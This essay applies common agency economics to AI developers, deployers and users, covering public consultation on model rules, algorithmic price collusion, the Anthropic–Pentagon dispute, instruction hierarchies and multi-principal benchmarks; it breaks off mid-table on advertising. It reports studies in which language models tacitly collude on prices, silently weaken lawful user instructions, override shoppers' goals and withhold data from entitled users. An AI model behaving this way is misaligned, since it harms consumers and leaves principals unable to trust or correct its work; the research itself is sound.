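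People hired to rate a model's outputs are not separate principals, because the developer decides how to combine their ratings. But their tastes may still affect the training score where the guidelines leave room for judgement. This influence is probably shrinking. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train language models, describes a shift from human-curated data to data that models generate according to stated objectives. As this happens, influence moves from the many people who rate answers to the few who write the objectives.

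### Asking the public

Developers have tried to consult people who would never organise on their own. A survey avoids Olson's collective action problem, since the developer pays to gather opinions and a thousand people can represent millions. But it gives participants nothing to withhold if the developer ignores them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", trained a model on it, and compared this model with one trained on the company's own rules. The two sets of rules overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at language and mathematics. It remained a research model, but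 in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covers a similar number of people over a wider geographical range. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data and could have been predicting what people like rather than applying the Spec.

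Disagreement was greatest over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model drafted amendments, which then went through internal review. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI (2025), one amendment that OpenAI adopted clarified that the model may write political material for a broad audience regardless of topic, politician or party. OpenAI rejected two proposals that many participants supported, one to allow political content tailored to particular people and the other to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI did not report how much the changes to the document's wording affected its models' behaviour.

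OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on political content. The participants judged single answers, but the danger of tailored persuasion comes from millions of messages and falls largely on people who didn't ask for them. A sample of users can express what users want and still leave out the interests of outsiders. But OpenAI, which would profit or lose from a change, also decided which risks were serious enough to block it. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy, which override the others.

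Unlike a principal's offer, a ranking of answers doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. OpenAI addressed this in a later analysis of data from the project. After ranking the answers, participants rated six criteria for a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so the data cannot show how many others shared the concern. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

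### When users win and organised groups lose

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the previous default model, from ChatGPT. Users protested on Reddit and other sites, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Many said they missed the older model's warmth, and some described it as a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and the company restored it that week.

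The protest can be reconciled with Olson's theory, even though hundreds of thousands of strangers are a group he would expect to stay silent. Protesting took each of them only a few minutes, and many already met in online forums for other reasons. Olson argued that large groups often gain political power as a by-product of such activities. Subscribers could also threaten to stop paying, which free users could not, and OpenAI restored the model only for subscribers. The concession was easy to make, because GPT-4o still existed and offering it as an option took nothing away from people who preferred GPT-5.

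The users' success was temporary. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users had more notice this time and organised again, but OpenAI still retired the model. These users may have felt just as strongly as before, but they made up a much smaller share of the company's customers.

The dispute over erotica is harder to interpret. In October 2025, two months after declining to adopt the participants' proposal, OpenAI said it would allow erotic content for adults. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". At that point, a diffuse group of users was getting what it wanted despite objections from an organised campaign group.

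By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from erotica. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reported that the company was giving priority to business tools, where revenue was clearest, while competition from Anthropic was growing. Tests of the feature had also run into problems, including difficulty removing references to incest and bestiality. The campaigners got the result they had asked for, but there is little sign that they caused it. Business customers did not have to lobby against erotica, because their spending made other work more profitable. The users who wanted the feature could not offer OpenAI comparable revenue.

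Organised companies have also lost when the agent was a government. In 2025 large technology companies and investors supported a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors and the attorneys general of 40 states had campaigned against the ban, so the vote looks more like Grossman and Helpman's case in which organised groups offset one another than like an unorganised public defeating a lobby.

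## One model serving competing firms and rival governments

A shared AI model can do everything a bank asks and still harm the bank through what it does for a rival. Economists call this a *direct externality* between principals, because the agent's work for one affects how well another does. When the principals are competing firms, sharing an agent may also let them charge customers more without agreeing to do so. Rival governments worry more about who else can influence the agent.

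### How firms can reach a cartel price through one agent

In *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, Bernheim and Whinston (1985) studied competing firms that separately choose a marketing agent, set their own prices and decide how to pay the agent. They found an equilibrium in which every firm uses the same agent, charges the cartel price and pays the agent only a commission, even though the firms could also pay for particular marketing actions.

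Suppose firms A and B sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Each sells 12 units, minus 2 for every $1 it charges, plus 1 for every $1 its rival charges. If they compete, both charge $4, sell 8 units and earn $32. If both charged $6, they would sell 6 units each and earn $36. But if B charged $6, A could earn $40.50 by charging $4.50, which would reduce B's profit to $27. Neither firm can rely on the other to keep its price at $6.

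Now suppose both firms use one agent. Each lets the agent keep all the profit from its product in return for a fixed fee of 36, an extreme form of commission. If A cuts its price to 4.5, the agent makes 40.5 on A's product but only 27 on B's. The agent still owes B 36, so it would pay A at most 31.5. Undercutting B would therefore reduce A's fee by 4.5, so both firms keep their prices at 6. In Bernheim and Whinston's words, the firms "sell out" to a single party, which has no reason to let one of its products undercut the other.

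This example needs strong assumptions. The agent must accept both contracts or neither, because if it could drop B's product, it would sell 9 units of A's at a price of 6, making 54 and owing only 36. A must also gain nothing by hiring its own agent, which holds if B would notice and lower its price, since A would then be back to earning 32. The agent must also be able to pay the fees in a bad year.

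Most AI developers do not fit this model, because they have no stake in their customers' profits. A developer that took a share of the profits of several competing firms would fit it much better.

### When the rivals keep their own profits

*Contractual Externalities and Common Agency Equilibria* (Martimort and Stole, 2003) models two retailers that buy the same good from one manufacturer, their shared agent, and sell it in the same market. Each retailer can contract for its own quantity but not for its rival's. With full information, sharing an agent does not produce a cartel, and the equilibria range from the *Cournot* outcome, in which two competing sellers each choose a quantity, down to a price equal to the cost of making one more unit.

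For example, suppose the market price is 12 minus total output, and the manufacturer's cost is half the square of total output. A cartel would sell 4 units at a price of 8. The Cournot outcome is 4.8 units at 7.2, and the fully competitive outcome is 6 units at 6. In Martimort and Stole's equilibria, total output can be anywhere from 4.8 to 6 units, so the retailers never get the cartel's price.

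This is because the manufacturer can shift output from one retailer to the other. If one retailer orders less to push up the price, the manufacturer can supply the other more cheaply, so it sells that retailer more. This response is strongest when what a retailer pays for each extra unit hardly changes with quantity, and the outcome is then close to full competition.

The marketing agent in the 1985 model has bought the profits of both firms, so it would lose money if prices fell. The manufacturer has no such stake. Rival banks that pay for a model by the token and keep their own profits are in much the same position as the retailers. When computing capacity is scarce, a bank that uses less of it leaves more for its competitor.

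### What a seller of pricing software would recommend

Pricing software gives a shared agent direct influence over rivals' prices. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, Harrington (2022) asked what prices a vendor would build into such software if it charged each firm a fixed fee. He ruled out fees tied to competitors' profits because a vendor paid that way "could effectively act as a cartel manager", as in the 1985 model.

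The vendor's advantage is that it can tell where demand is strong. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) uses demand curves like the one for firms A and B. Suppose the 12 in that example is an average across local markets, half of which have 9 and half 15. The table shows the prices when every firm has the software and follows it.

| Who sets the price | Weak demand | Strong demand | Average |
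|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, unable to tell markets apart | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each firm, with software of its own | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| A vendor that supplies every firm | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| A cartel | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 |

The vendor earns the most when firms profit much more with the software than without it. If the vendor raised the average price that firms charge, a firm without the software could do well by undercutting the others, so firms would pay less for the software. Wider price swings avoid this problem because they raise the profits of firms with the software but don't help a firm without it, which can't tell strong markets from weak ones.

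Customers still lose, because they buy most where the price has gone up. In the example, moving from separate software to a shared vendor raises each firm's average profit before the fee from 34 to 34.25. Customers' surplus (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) falls from 34 to about 33.1 per firm.

Harrington and Ortner also consider firms that can ignore the recommended prices. Each would like to charge slightly less than recommended when demand is strong, so the vendor threatens to stop serving firms that do. The threat works better on firms that care more about future profits. Harrington discloses that a defendant in private litigation over such software had retained him, though nobody connected with the litigation funded the study.

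Harrington (2024) turned the theory into a test for an unlawful agreement. The average price that adopters of the software charge should rise with the number of adopters if firms coordinate their decisions to adopt, but should not depend on that number if they decide independently.

### Rents, fuel and the RealPage case

Evidence from real markets is less reassuring than the theory. Harrington and Ortner cite a study of American apartment rents in which Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) found both procompetitive and anticompetitive effects. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, as the theory predicts. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software, and Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a typical unit.

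Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not observe which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose at stations with nearby competitors but not at local monopolies. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The increase was 28% in a 2020 version of the study.

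By Harrington's test, that pattern points to coordinated adoption. But the margins took about a year to rise, which suggests that the software gradually learned not to undercut its rivals. In Harrington's model, the vendor fixes the pricing rule in advance, so the model leaves out this kind of learning. Someone using the test could therefore mistake learning for an agreement.

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. In a separate class action, 26 landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The software would not be allowed to use competitors' confidential data to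 recommend current rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage would pay no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

The proposed terms would stop the vendor from passing current information between rivals. They would do less about the vendor's incentive to make rents swing more, because in Harrington's theory that incentive comes from selling one product to many competitors. A vendor could still make rents swing more using public data or the data of the landlord receiving the recommendation.

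### Language models that set prices

Suppose two rival shops use the same language model to set prices. Unlike in the case alleged against RealPage, the developer keeps each shop's information from reaching the other. The two copies of the model may still behave alike, and each may learn that price cuts provoke retaliation. The developer is a common agent, but each copy sets prices for only one shop.

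Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether two copies of GPT-4 would collude when setting the prices of competing products. In each of 300 rounds, each copy saw past prices and its own sales and could leave notes for itself, but it could not communicate with the other. In the simulated market, ordinary competitors would charge about 1.47 times cost and a monopolist about 1.92 times. The copies settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

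The wording of the instructions made a large difference to prices. One version included an instruction not to undermine profitability. Another included the statement that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but higher with the first version, and the model's notes suggested it was avoiding a price war. A shop owner could easily have written either version without thinking about collusion.

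Later experiments found other forms of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models chose how much of several goods to produce and, without communicating, divided the market so that each specialised. It also cites Affonso (2026), who found that online platforms and sellers can independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, which harms consumers without any agreement between the firms.

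*Institutional AI* tested two remedies on six combinations of models, with 90 runs for each remedy. Instructions that forbade collusion had no reliable effect. Published rules with penalties, which a separate program enforced, reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. Agency theory would predict this difference, since only the penalties changed the models' rewards.

These simulations have few sellers and simple products, and real shops can change suppliers or override the model. The fuel study still gives them some support, since it found higher margins among real sellers that used pricing software. We don't yet know whether sellers are more likely to coordinate when their models come from one developer than when they come from several. *Institutional AI* included pairs of models from different developers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where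 sellers use different models.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those limits in place.

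That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

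Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Letters dated 3 March formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that no American company had received this designation before. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

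On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that manipulating a system requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions were irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

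On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

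### A principal that objects to the developer's influence

We can read this dispute as a conflict between two of Claude's principals, the Pentagon and Anthropic, its developer. A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military decisions.

The memorandum was wrong about the deployed model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The company also could not see the military's prompts, so it could enforce its two limits only as contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

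The concern is more reasonable for future models. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as saying that AI "three months from now will be totally different". Whoever trains the next model influences how it behaves, and the Pentagon can only partly check the result by testing it before use. But this is true of every outside developer, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

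Anthropic is also an agent, with the Pentagon as one of many principals. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but it also tried to make its contractors drop Anthropic. The Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By controlling other customers' spending, the Pentagon became a much larger principal than its own budget for Claude would make it.

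The theory predicts that a developer will give up a limit if it would lose more by refusing than the limit is worth to it. Anthropic's refusal therefore shows that it valued the two limits highly, expected the courts to undo the punishment, or thought that staff and other customers would reward it, though we can't determine which from the theory. The theory also predicts that one developer's refusal will have little effect if others will do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

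Common agency theory does not cover parts of the dispute. Its models let the agent turn down an offer and stop work, but the Defense Production Act might have taken away that choice. In the basic models, the agent also knows what each principal is offering and what it must do in return, whereas Anthropic supplied an AI model for secret work that it could not observe. The theory's models place no legal limits on why a principal may reward or punish an agent, but Judge Lin ruled that the Constitution forbids the government from punishing a company for criticising it.

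### Restricted access and national models

A government may also want to keep its rivals from using a model at all. Suppose a model is worth 10 to each of two governments, and each loses 6 if the other has it. Each would pay the developer up to 6 to exclude the other, but up to 10 for its own access, so the developer would serve both. Paying to exclude a rival works only if the rival's use would harm the payer by more than the model is worth to the rival. This is more likely for military uses than for office work.

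A government with legal power over the developer can order the exclusion without outbidding anyone. Developers also exclude customers by choice. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that were more than half owned by firms based in countries it does not serve, such as China. It said such companies might have to share data with their governments. In April 2026 it announced it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior US officials. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, soon began using the model, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order.

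Governments that fear losing access to a shared model, or distrust those who influence it, can pay for their own. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build national models, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. The following month, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model. Anyone can inspect its training data and methods, which also reduces the problem of hidden action.

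A national model is expensive because no other customers share the cost. Suppose a foreign model is worth 70 to a government and costs 10. A national model would be worth 80, because it suits local needs better, but would cost 50. The government gains 60 from the foreign model and 30 from its own. It should build its own only if it thinks it is more likely than not to lose access to the foreign one, or if others' influence over the foreign model would reduce its value to the government by more than 30. A small country might do better to adapt an open model, although the adapted model would keep whatever the original developer had trained into it.

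National models also remove a possible check on governments. Anthropic could refuse to permit mass surveillance because it was a separate company with other customers. A developer that depends on one government for money and computing power would find it much harder to refuse, and the people under surveillance would still have no say in the contract.

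## When several parties instruct one model at the same time

An AI model often takes instructions from several parties in the same conversation. Suppose a bank's loan team shares one assistant. The AI developer has trained the model to follow certain rules, the bank has given it standing instructions, and two loan officers send it conflicting requests. The model is now the agent, and since nobody pays it, conflicts between these parties have to be settled by something other than money.

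### How developers rank the parties

OpenAI and Anthropic settle most conflicts with a ranking. OpenAI's is the chain of command in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order adopted in September 2025 was Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Root and System hold OpenAI's own rules, "Developer" means the deployer, and Guidelines are defaults that others can change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help making a bomb, and a safety rule outranks the request. In another, a user asks the model to roast them, and the model should generally do it because the policy against abuse ranks below the user.

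OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version of the Model Spec reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it includes an updated chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, deployers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

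Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names Anthropic, operators (its word for deployers) and users as Claude's principals. Its chapter *Understanding Principals* gives Anthropic the highest authority, but only for decisions made through the company's official processes, which government regulation can influence. A regulator therefore influences Claude mainly through Anthropic. Apart from a few hard constraints, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh considerations together instead of following a checklist. The ranking of principals is also not strict, since an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

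### What a ranking settles and what it leaves open

In a menu auction, someone who valued help with a bomb highly enough could buy that help. Ranking the principals prevents this, because no offer from a user can outweigh a rule set at a higher level. The ranking also stops principals from undoing one another's offers, which they do in the 1986 model.

The drawback of ranking the parties is that it ignores how much each one cares. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to keep answers under 100 words, and a customer needs a full explanation. The limit is worth 1 to the bank, and the explanation is worth 10 to the customer. The customer would pay the bank to drop the limit, but the limit stays because the bank ranks higher. OpenAI reduces this problem by placing many of its own preferences at the lowest level, where users can override them. A deployer can do the same by wording its instructions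 as defaults.

Two loan officers who are both users have the same rank, so rank can't settle a conflict between their instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's document, describes a tie-break in which explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later instructions override earlier ones. Following the later instruction works well when one person changes their mind, but with two people it favours whoever writes last, so each has a reason to wait or to keep repeating the request. Anthropic's constitution lets an operator, in this case the bank, specify which users have authority over which matters, but the bank has to decide this in advance.

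Loan applicants have no rank, so they depend on rules that a ranked party chooses to write. OpenAI, for example, requires its models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Anthropic asks Claude to be considerate towards people who are not its principals, without representing their interests. Applicants can benefit from such rules but cannot instruct the model to apply them.

### Whether models follow their instructions

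Even a single principal cannot assume that a model will follow instructions. In an early experiment, *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both models overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. GPT-3.5 adapted its behaviour more to what each side knew, while GPT-4 adhered more rigidly to its earlier training.

The problem persists in much newer models. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests each, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. Anthropic's preference for judgement over rules might explain the gap, but so might other differences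 in training. Silent changes are harder to contest than open refusals because the user may never notice them.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with several users at once. In the first task, the model received conflicting requests and had to follow those of the more senior person. For example, a chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it. The second task put the model in charge of confidential data, such as a salary database, which only some users were allowed to see. Other users tried to gain access by falsely claiming authority. In the third task, the model had to find a meeting time by asking people when they were free.

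The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models.

| Model | Choosing which requests to follow | Carrying them out | Protecting private data | Helping authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

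These models usually identified the right requests, but disagreement between users made them worse at carrying those requests out. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5.8% when users agreed to 13.2% when they disagreed. The failure rate of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 14% to 38%.

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked private data, partly because it also withheld much information from people entitled to it. A company that measured only leaks would rank it first, which is the distortion Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. Privacy protection also weakened over long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test before deployment could easily miss the problem.

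Scheduling was hardest, even though the users had no secrets to protect and mostly wanted the same thing. Models often failed to ask for missing information, or settled on a time too early. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of cases when users stated all their constraints at the start, but in 75.0% when they revealed only some. Models also succeeded less often with larger groups.

Developers mostly train models on conversations with one user. The interfaces in the study had no separate roles for different people, so Yang and colleagues had to put everyone's messages into a single user role and label them with names. They tried writing the access policy into the prompt and filtering requests before the model saw them, but the effects varied, and they recommend checking permissions outside the model. This seems right for the salary database, since ordinary software can check whether someone is on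 a list. Permission checks would help much less when two loan officers both have permission but want different things.

A language model simulated the users in the two multi-round tasks, and the rule that senior people prevail was an assumption of the test. Yang and colleagues warn that building seniority into real assistants could reinforce existing power inequalities.

### Training a model to be loyal

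A model may also have to deal with someone who is not its principal. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act for one person against an outside party, such as a tenant's assistant negotiating with a landlord. It measures how much private information the other side could work out from a model's reply, and how often the model made the right decision after reading manipulative claims.

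The leakage score, which gives more weight to more damaging facts, was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for GPT-5.5, and between 37% and 58% for small open models. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the tenant's budget. Misleading material led to wrong decisions in about 12% of cases for Claude Opus 4.8, about 16% for GPT-5.5, and 41% to 48% for the small models.

Prompting the models to reason about loyalty cut leakage from 37% to 19% in Llama 3.1 8B, made almost no difference to Marin 8B, and slightly increased leakage in Claude Opus 4.8. Training worked better. Huang and colleagues had a second model read each reply and try to reconstruct the principal's secrets, and they set the reward to the reply's usefulness to the principal minus half the leakage score.

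| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin 8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |

The replies also became more useful to the principal, so the models were not protecting secrets simply by saying less. The models did not seem to have learned to lie, either. Human reviewers confirmed false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of the replies they sampled, and the rates were similar before and after training. When Huang and colleagues removed the step in which the second model reconstructs secrets, leakage was 22.6 percentage points higher.

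This kind of loyalty requires clarity about whom the model represents. If a letting agency's assistant takes instructions from both the tenant and the landlord, each is a principal, and a fact that helps one may hurt the other. Training the model to protect "the principal" cannot settle which of them should get the information. If the landlord is not a principal, a more loyal model tells the landlord less. That is ordinary bargaining when the model withholds the tenant's budget, but it would be harmful if the model withheld a danger to the building. Huang and colleagues give legal duties and the welfare of third parties priority over loyalty, but they left out cases where the law requires disclosure, so their results don't show how a trained model would handle such a case.

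### Why principals may misreport what they want

If no principal outranks the others, the model could try to choose whatever is best for them overall. This requires accurate information about their preferences, which they may have reason to misrepresent.

Suppose a sales manager and an engineer share an assistant that will write a short, medium or long report. The manager values the three lengths at 10, 7 and 0, and the engineer at 1, 6 and 10. The totals are 11, 13 and 10, so an assistant that maximises the total writes the medium report. But if the manager claims a medium report is worthless, its apparent total falls to 6 and the assistant writes the short one. The manager gains 3 and the engineer loses 5.

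*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), connects this problem to the theory of voting. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help people without knowing at first what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and never rewards a false vote, one voter must control the result. A strict ranking of the parties prevents manipulation in the same way. The top party has no reason to lie because it gets what it asks for, and the parties below can't influence anything it cares about.

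Fickinger and colleagues looked for a milder solution. In their game, people first choose among options for themselves and live with the results, and the robot then acts to maximise everyone's total gain. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot may have to pick options they like less, and the researchers examined how far this discourages lying. People give up nothing when they type an instruction to a chatbot, so a shared office assistant lacks this protection. An assistant that learned from what the manager and engineer read, instead of what they said they wanted, might be harder to fool.

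### Letting objectives compete for influence

Common agency theory suggests another way to combine conflicting aims, by letting them bid. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents CAGE, a system that does this while a model writes. The principals are objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each has its own *reward model*, which is trained to score text. The language model is frozen, meaning its internal numbers do not change.

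At each step, the language model has a set of candidate tokens with probabilities π₀. Objective j gives the candidates scores qʲ, and the user sets a weight wʲ for how much that objective matters. The objective then places an incentive yʲ on each candidate, which cannot be negative or exceed wʲqʲ. If Y is the total of these incentives, the new probabilities are proportional to

π₀ · exp(Y/τ)

The larger the constant τ, the less a given incentive changes the model's token probabilities. With τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, an incentive of 0.1 on one of two equally likely tokens raises that token's probability from 50% to 73%.

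Each objective's payoff is π·(wʲqʲ − yʲ), the expected value of the next token to that objective minus the expected incentive it provides. Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium probabilities and total incentive are unique.

Free-riding occurs among objectives much as it does among customers. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the first is worth 1 in total and the second nothing. By the formulas above, a single objective that holds the whole value raises the first token's probability to 88%. Two objectives worth 0.5 each raise it to only 77%. With ten worth 0.1 each, the offers are all zero and the probability stays at 50%. Chen and colleagues give a formula for what the equilibrium maximises, but it omits the term for the other principals' payments, (J − 1)y₀ in Bernheim and Whinston's version, and so would give 75% for two objectives. Weak incentives may do less damage here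 than in a market, because staying close to the original model helps to keep the text varied.

In the main experiment, CAGE balanced helpfulness against harmlessness on 1,000 test prompts, using Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. It scored 261 on a standard measure of the range and quality of the available trade-offs, compared with 114 for the best competing method. On a measure of how well the answers matched the user's weights, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.51. Reward models of the same small size could also steer the much larger Alpaca-65B, improving the two scores by 36% and 15%. With humour as a third objective and a different base model, the gains were smaller, at about 1% and 6%.

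These results are good for a method that doesn't retrain the language model, but reward models scored the answers too, so the results don't establish that people would prefer those answers. Chen and colleagues also prove that small errors in the reward models cause only small changes in the output. However, the proof requires τ to be far above 0.1 unless the rewards are tiny, so it probably doesn't cover their experiments.

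CAGE avoids the problem of dishonest principals because a reward model has no interests of its own and so cannot gain by misreporting. The problem now lies with whoever builds the reward models and sets the weights. An objective without a reward model adds no incentive for any token, however much that objective matters to someone. If nobody has trained a reward model for careful treatment of loan applicants' records, CAGE will choose the same words whether a careless answer would harm the applicants slightly or severely.

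## Models paid for by advertisers

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, and since February 2026 advertisers have covered part of the cost. Free users still reward OpenAI with their attention, which it can sell to advertisers who want a chance to influence what those users see. Both groups are principals of OpenAI, which can sometimes earn more by serving one at the other's expense.

### How a platform treats its two sides

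The economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole developed the theory of *two-sided markets* in the early 2000s, with payment cards as a leading example. A card company needs both shoppers and shops. Rochet and Tirole call a market two-sided if moving a charge from one side to the other changes the number of transactions while the total charge stays the same.

Mark Armstrong's 2006 model gives a formula for the price that a monopoly platform charges each user:

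price = cost of serving a user − what another user is worth to the other side + markup

The markup is the number of users divided by the number who would leave if the price rose by $1.

Suppose 12 million people might use a chatbot, and its value to them ranges evenly from $0 to $6 a month. Each user costs $1 a month to serve. Without advertising, the developer's most profitable price is $3.50, and 5 million people pay it. If advertisers will pay $7 a month for each user, the formula gives 1 − 7 + 12/2 = 0, so the chatbot is free and everyone uses it. If the value ranged from $0 to $12 instead, half as many people would leave for each $1 increase in price, and the developer would charge $3 even with the advertising.

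The developer treats users well because they leave easily. Armstrong found that competition can strengthen this effect. When each user uses only one platform and advertisers buy space on all of them, the platforms compete hard for users but charge advertisers monopoly prices, because each platform is the only way to reach its users.

### When users cannot see the bias

Now suppose the developer can bias the free chatbot's answers towards sponsors. Advertisers then pay $2 more per user, but each user loses $3 through more expensive or less suitable purchases. The result depends on how much of that loss users notice.

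| Arrangement | Users (millions) | Developer's profit ($ millions) | Users' net gain ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $3.50, no ads | 5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Free, with ads and neutral answers | 12 | 72 | 36 |
| Free, with tilted answers, users notice the whole loss | 6 | 48 | 9 |
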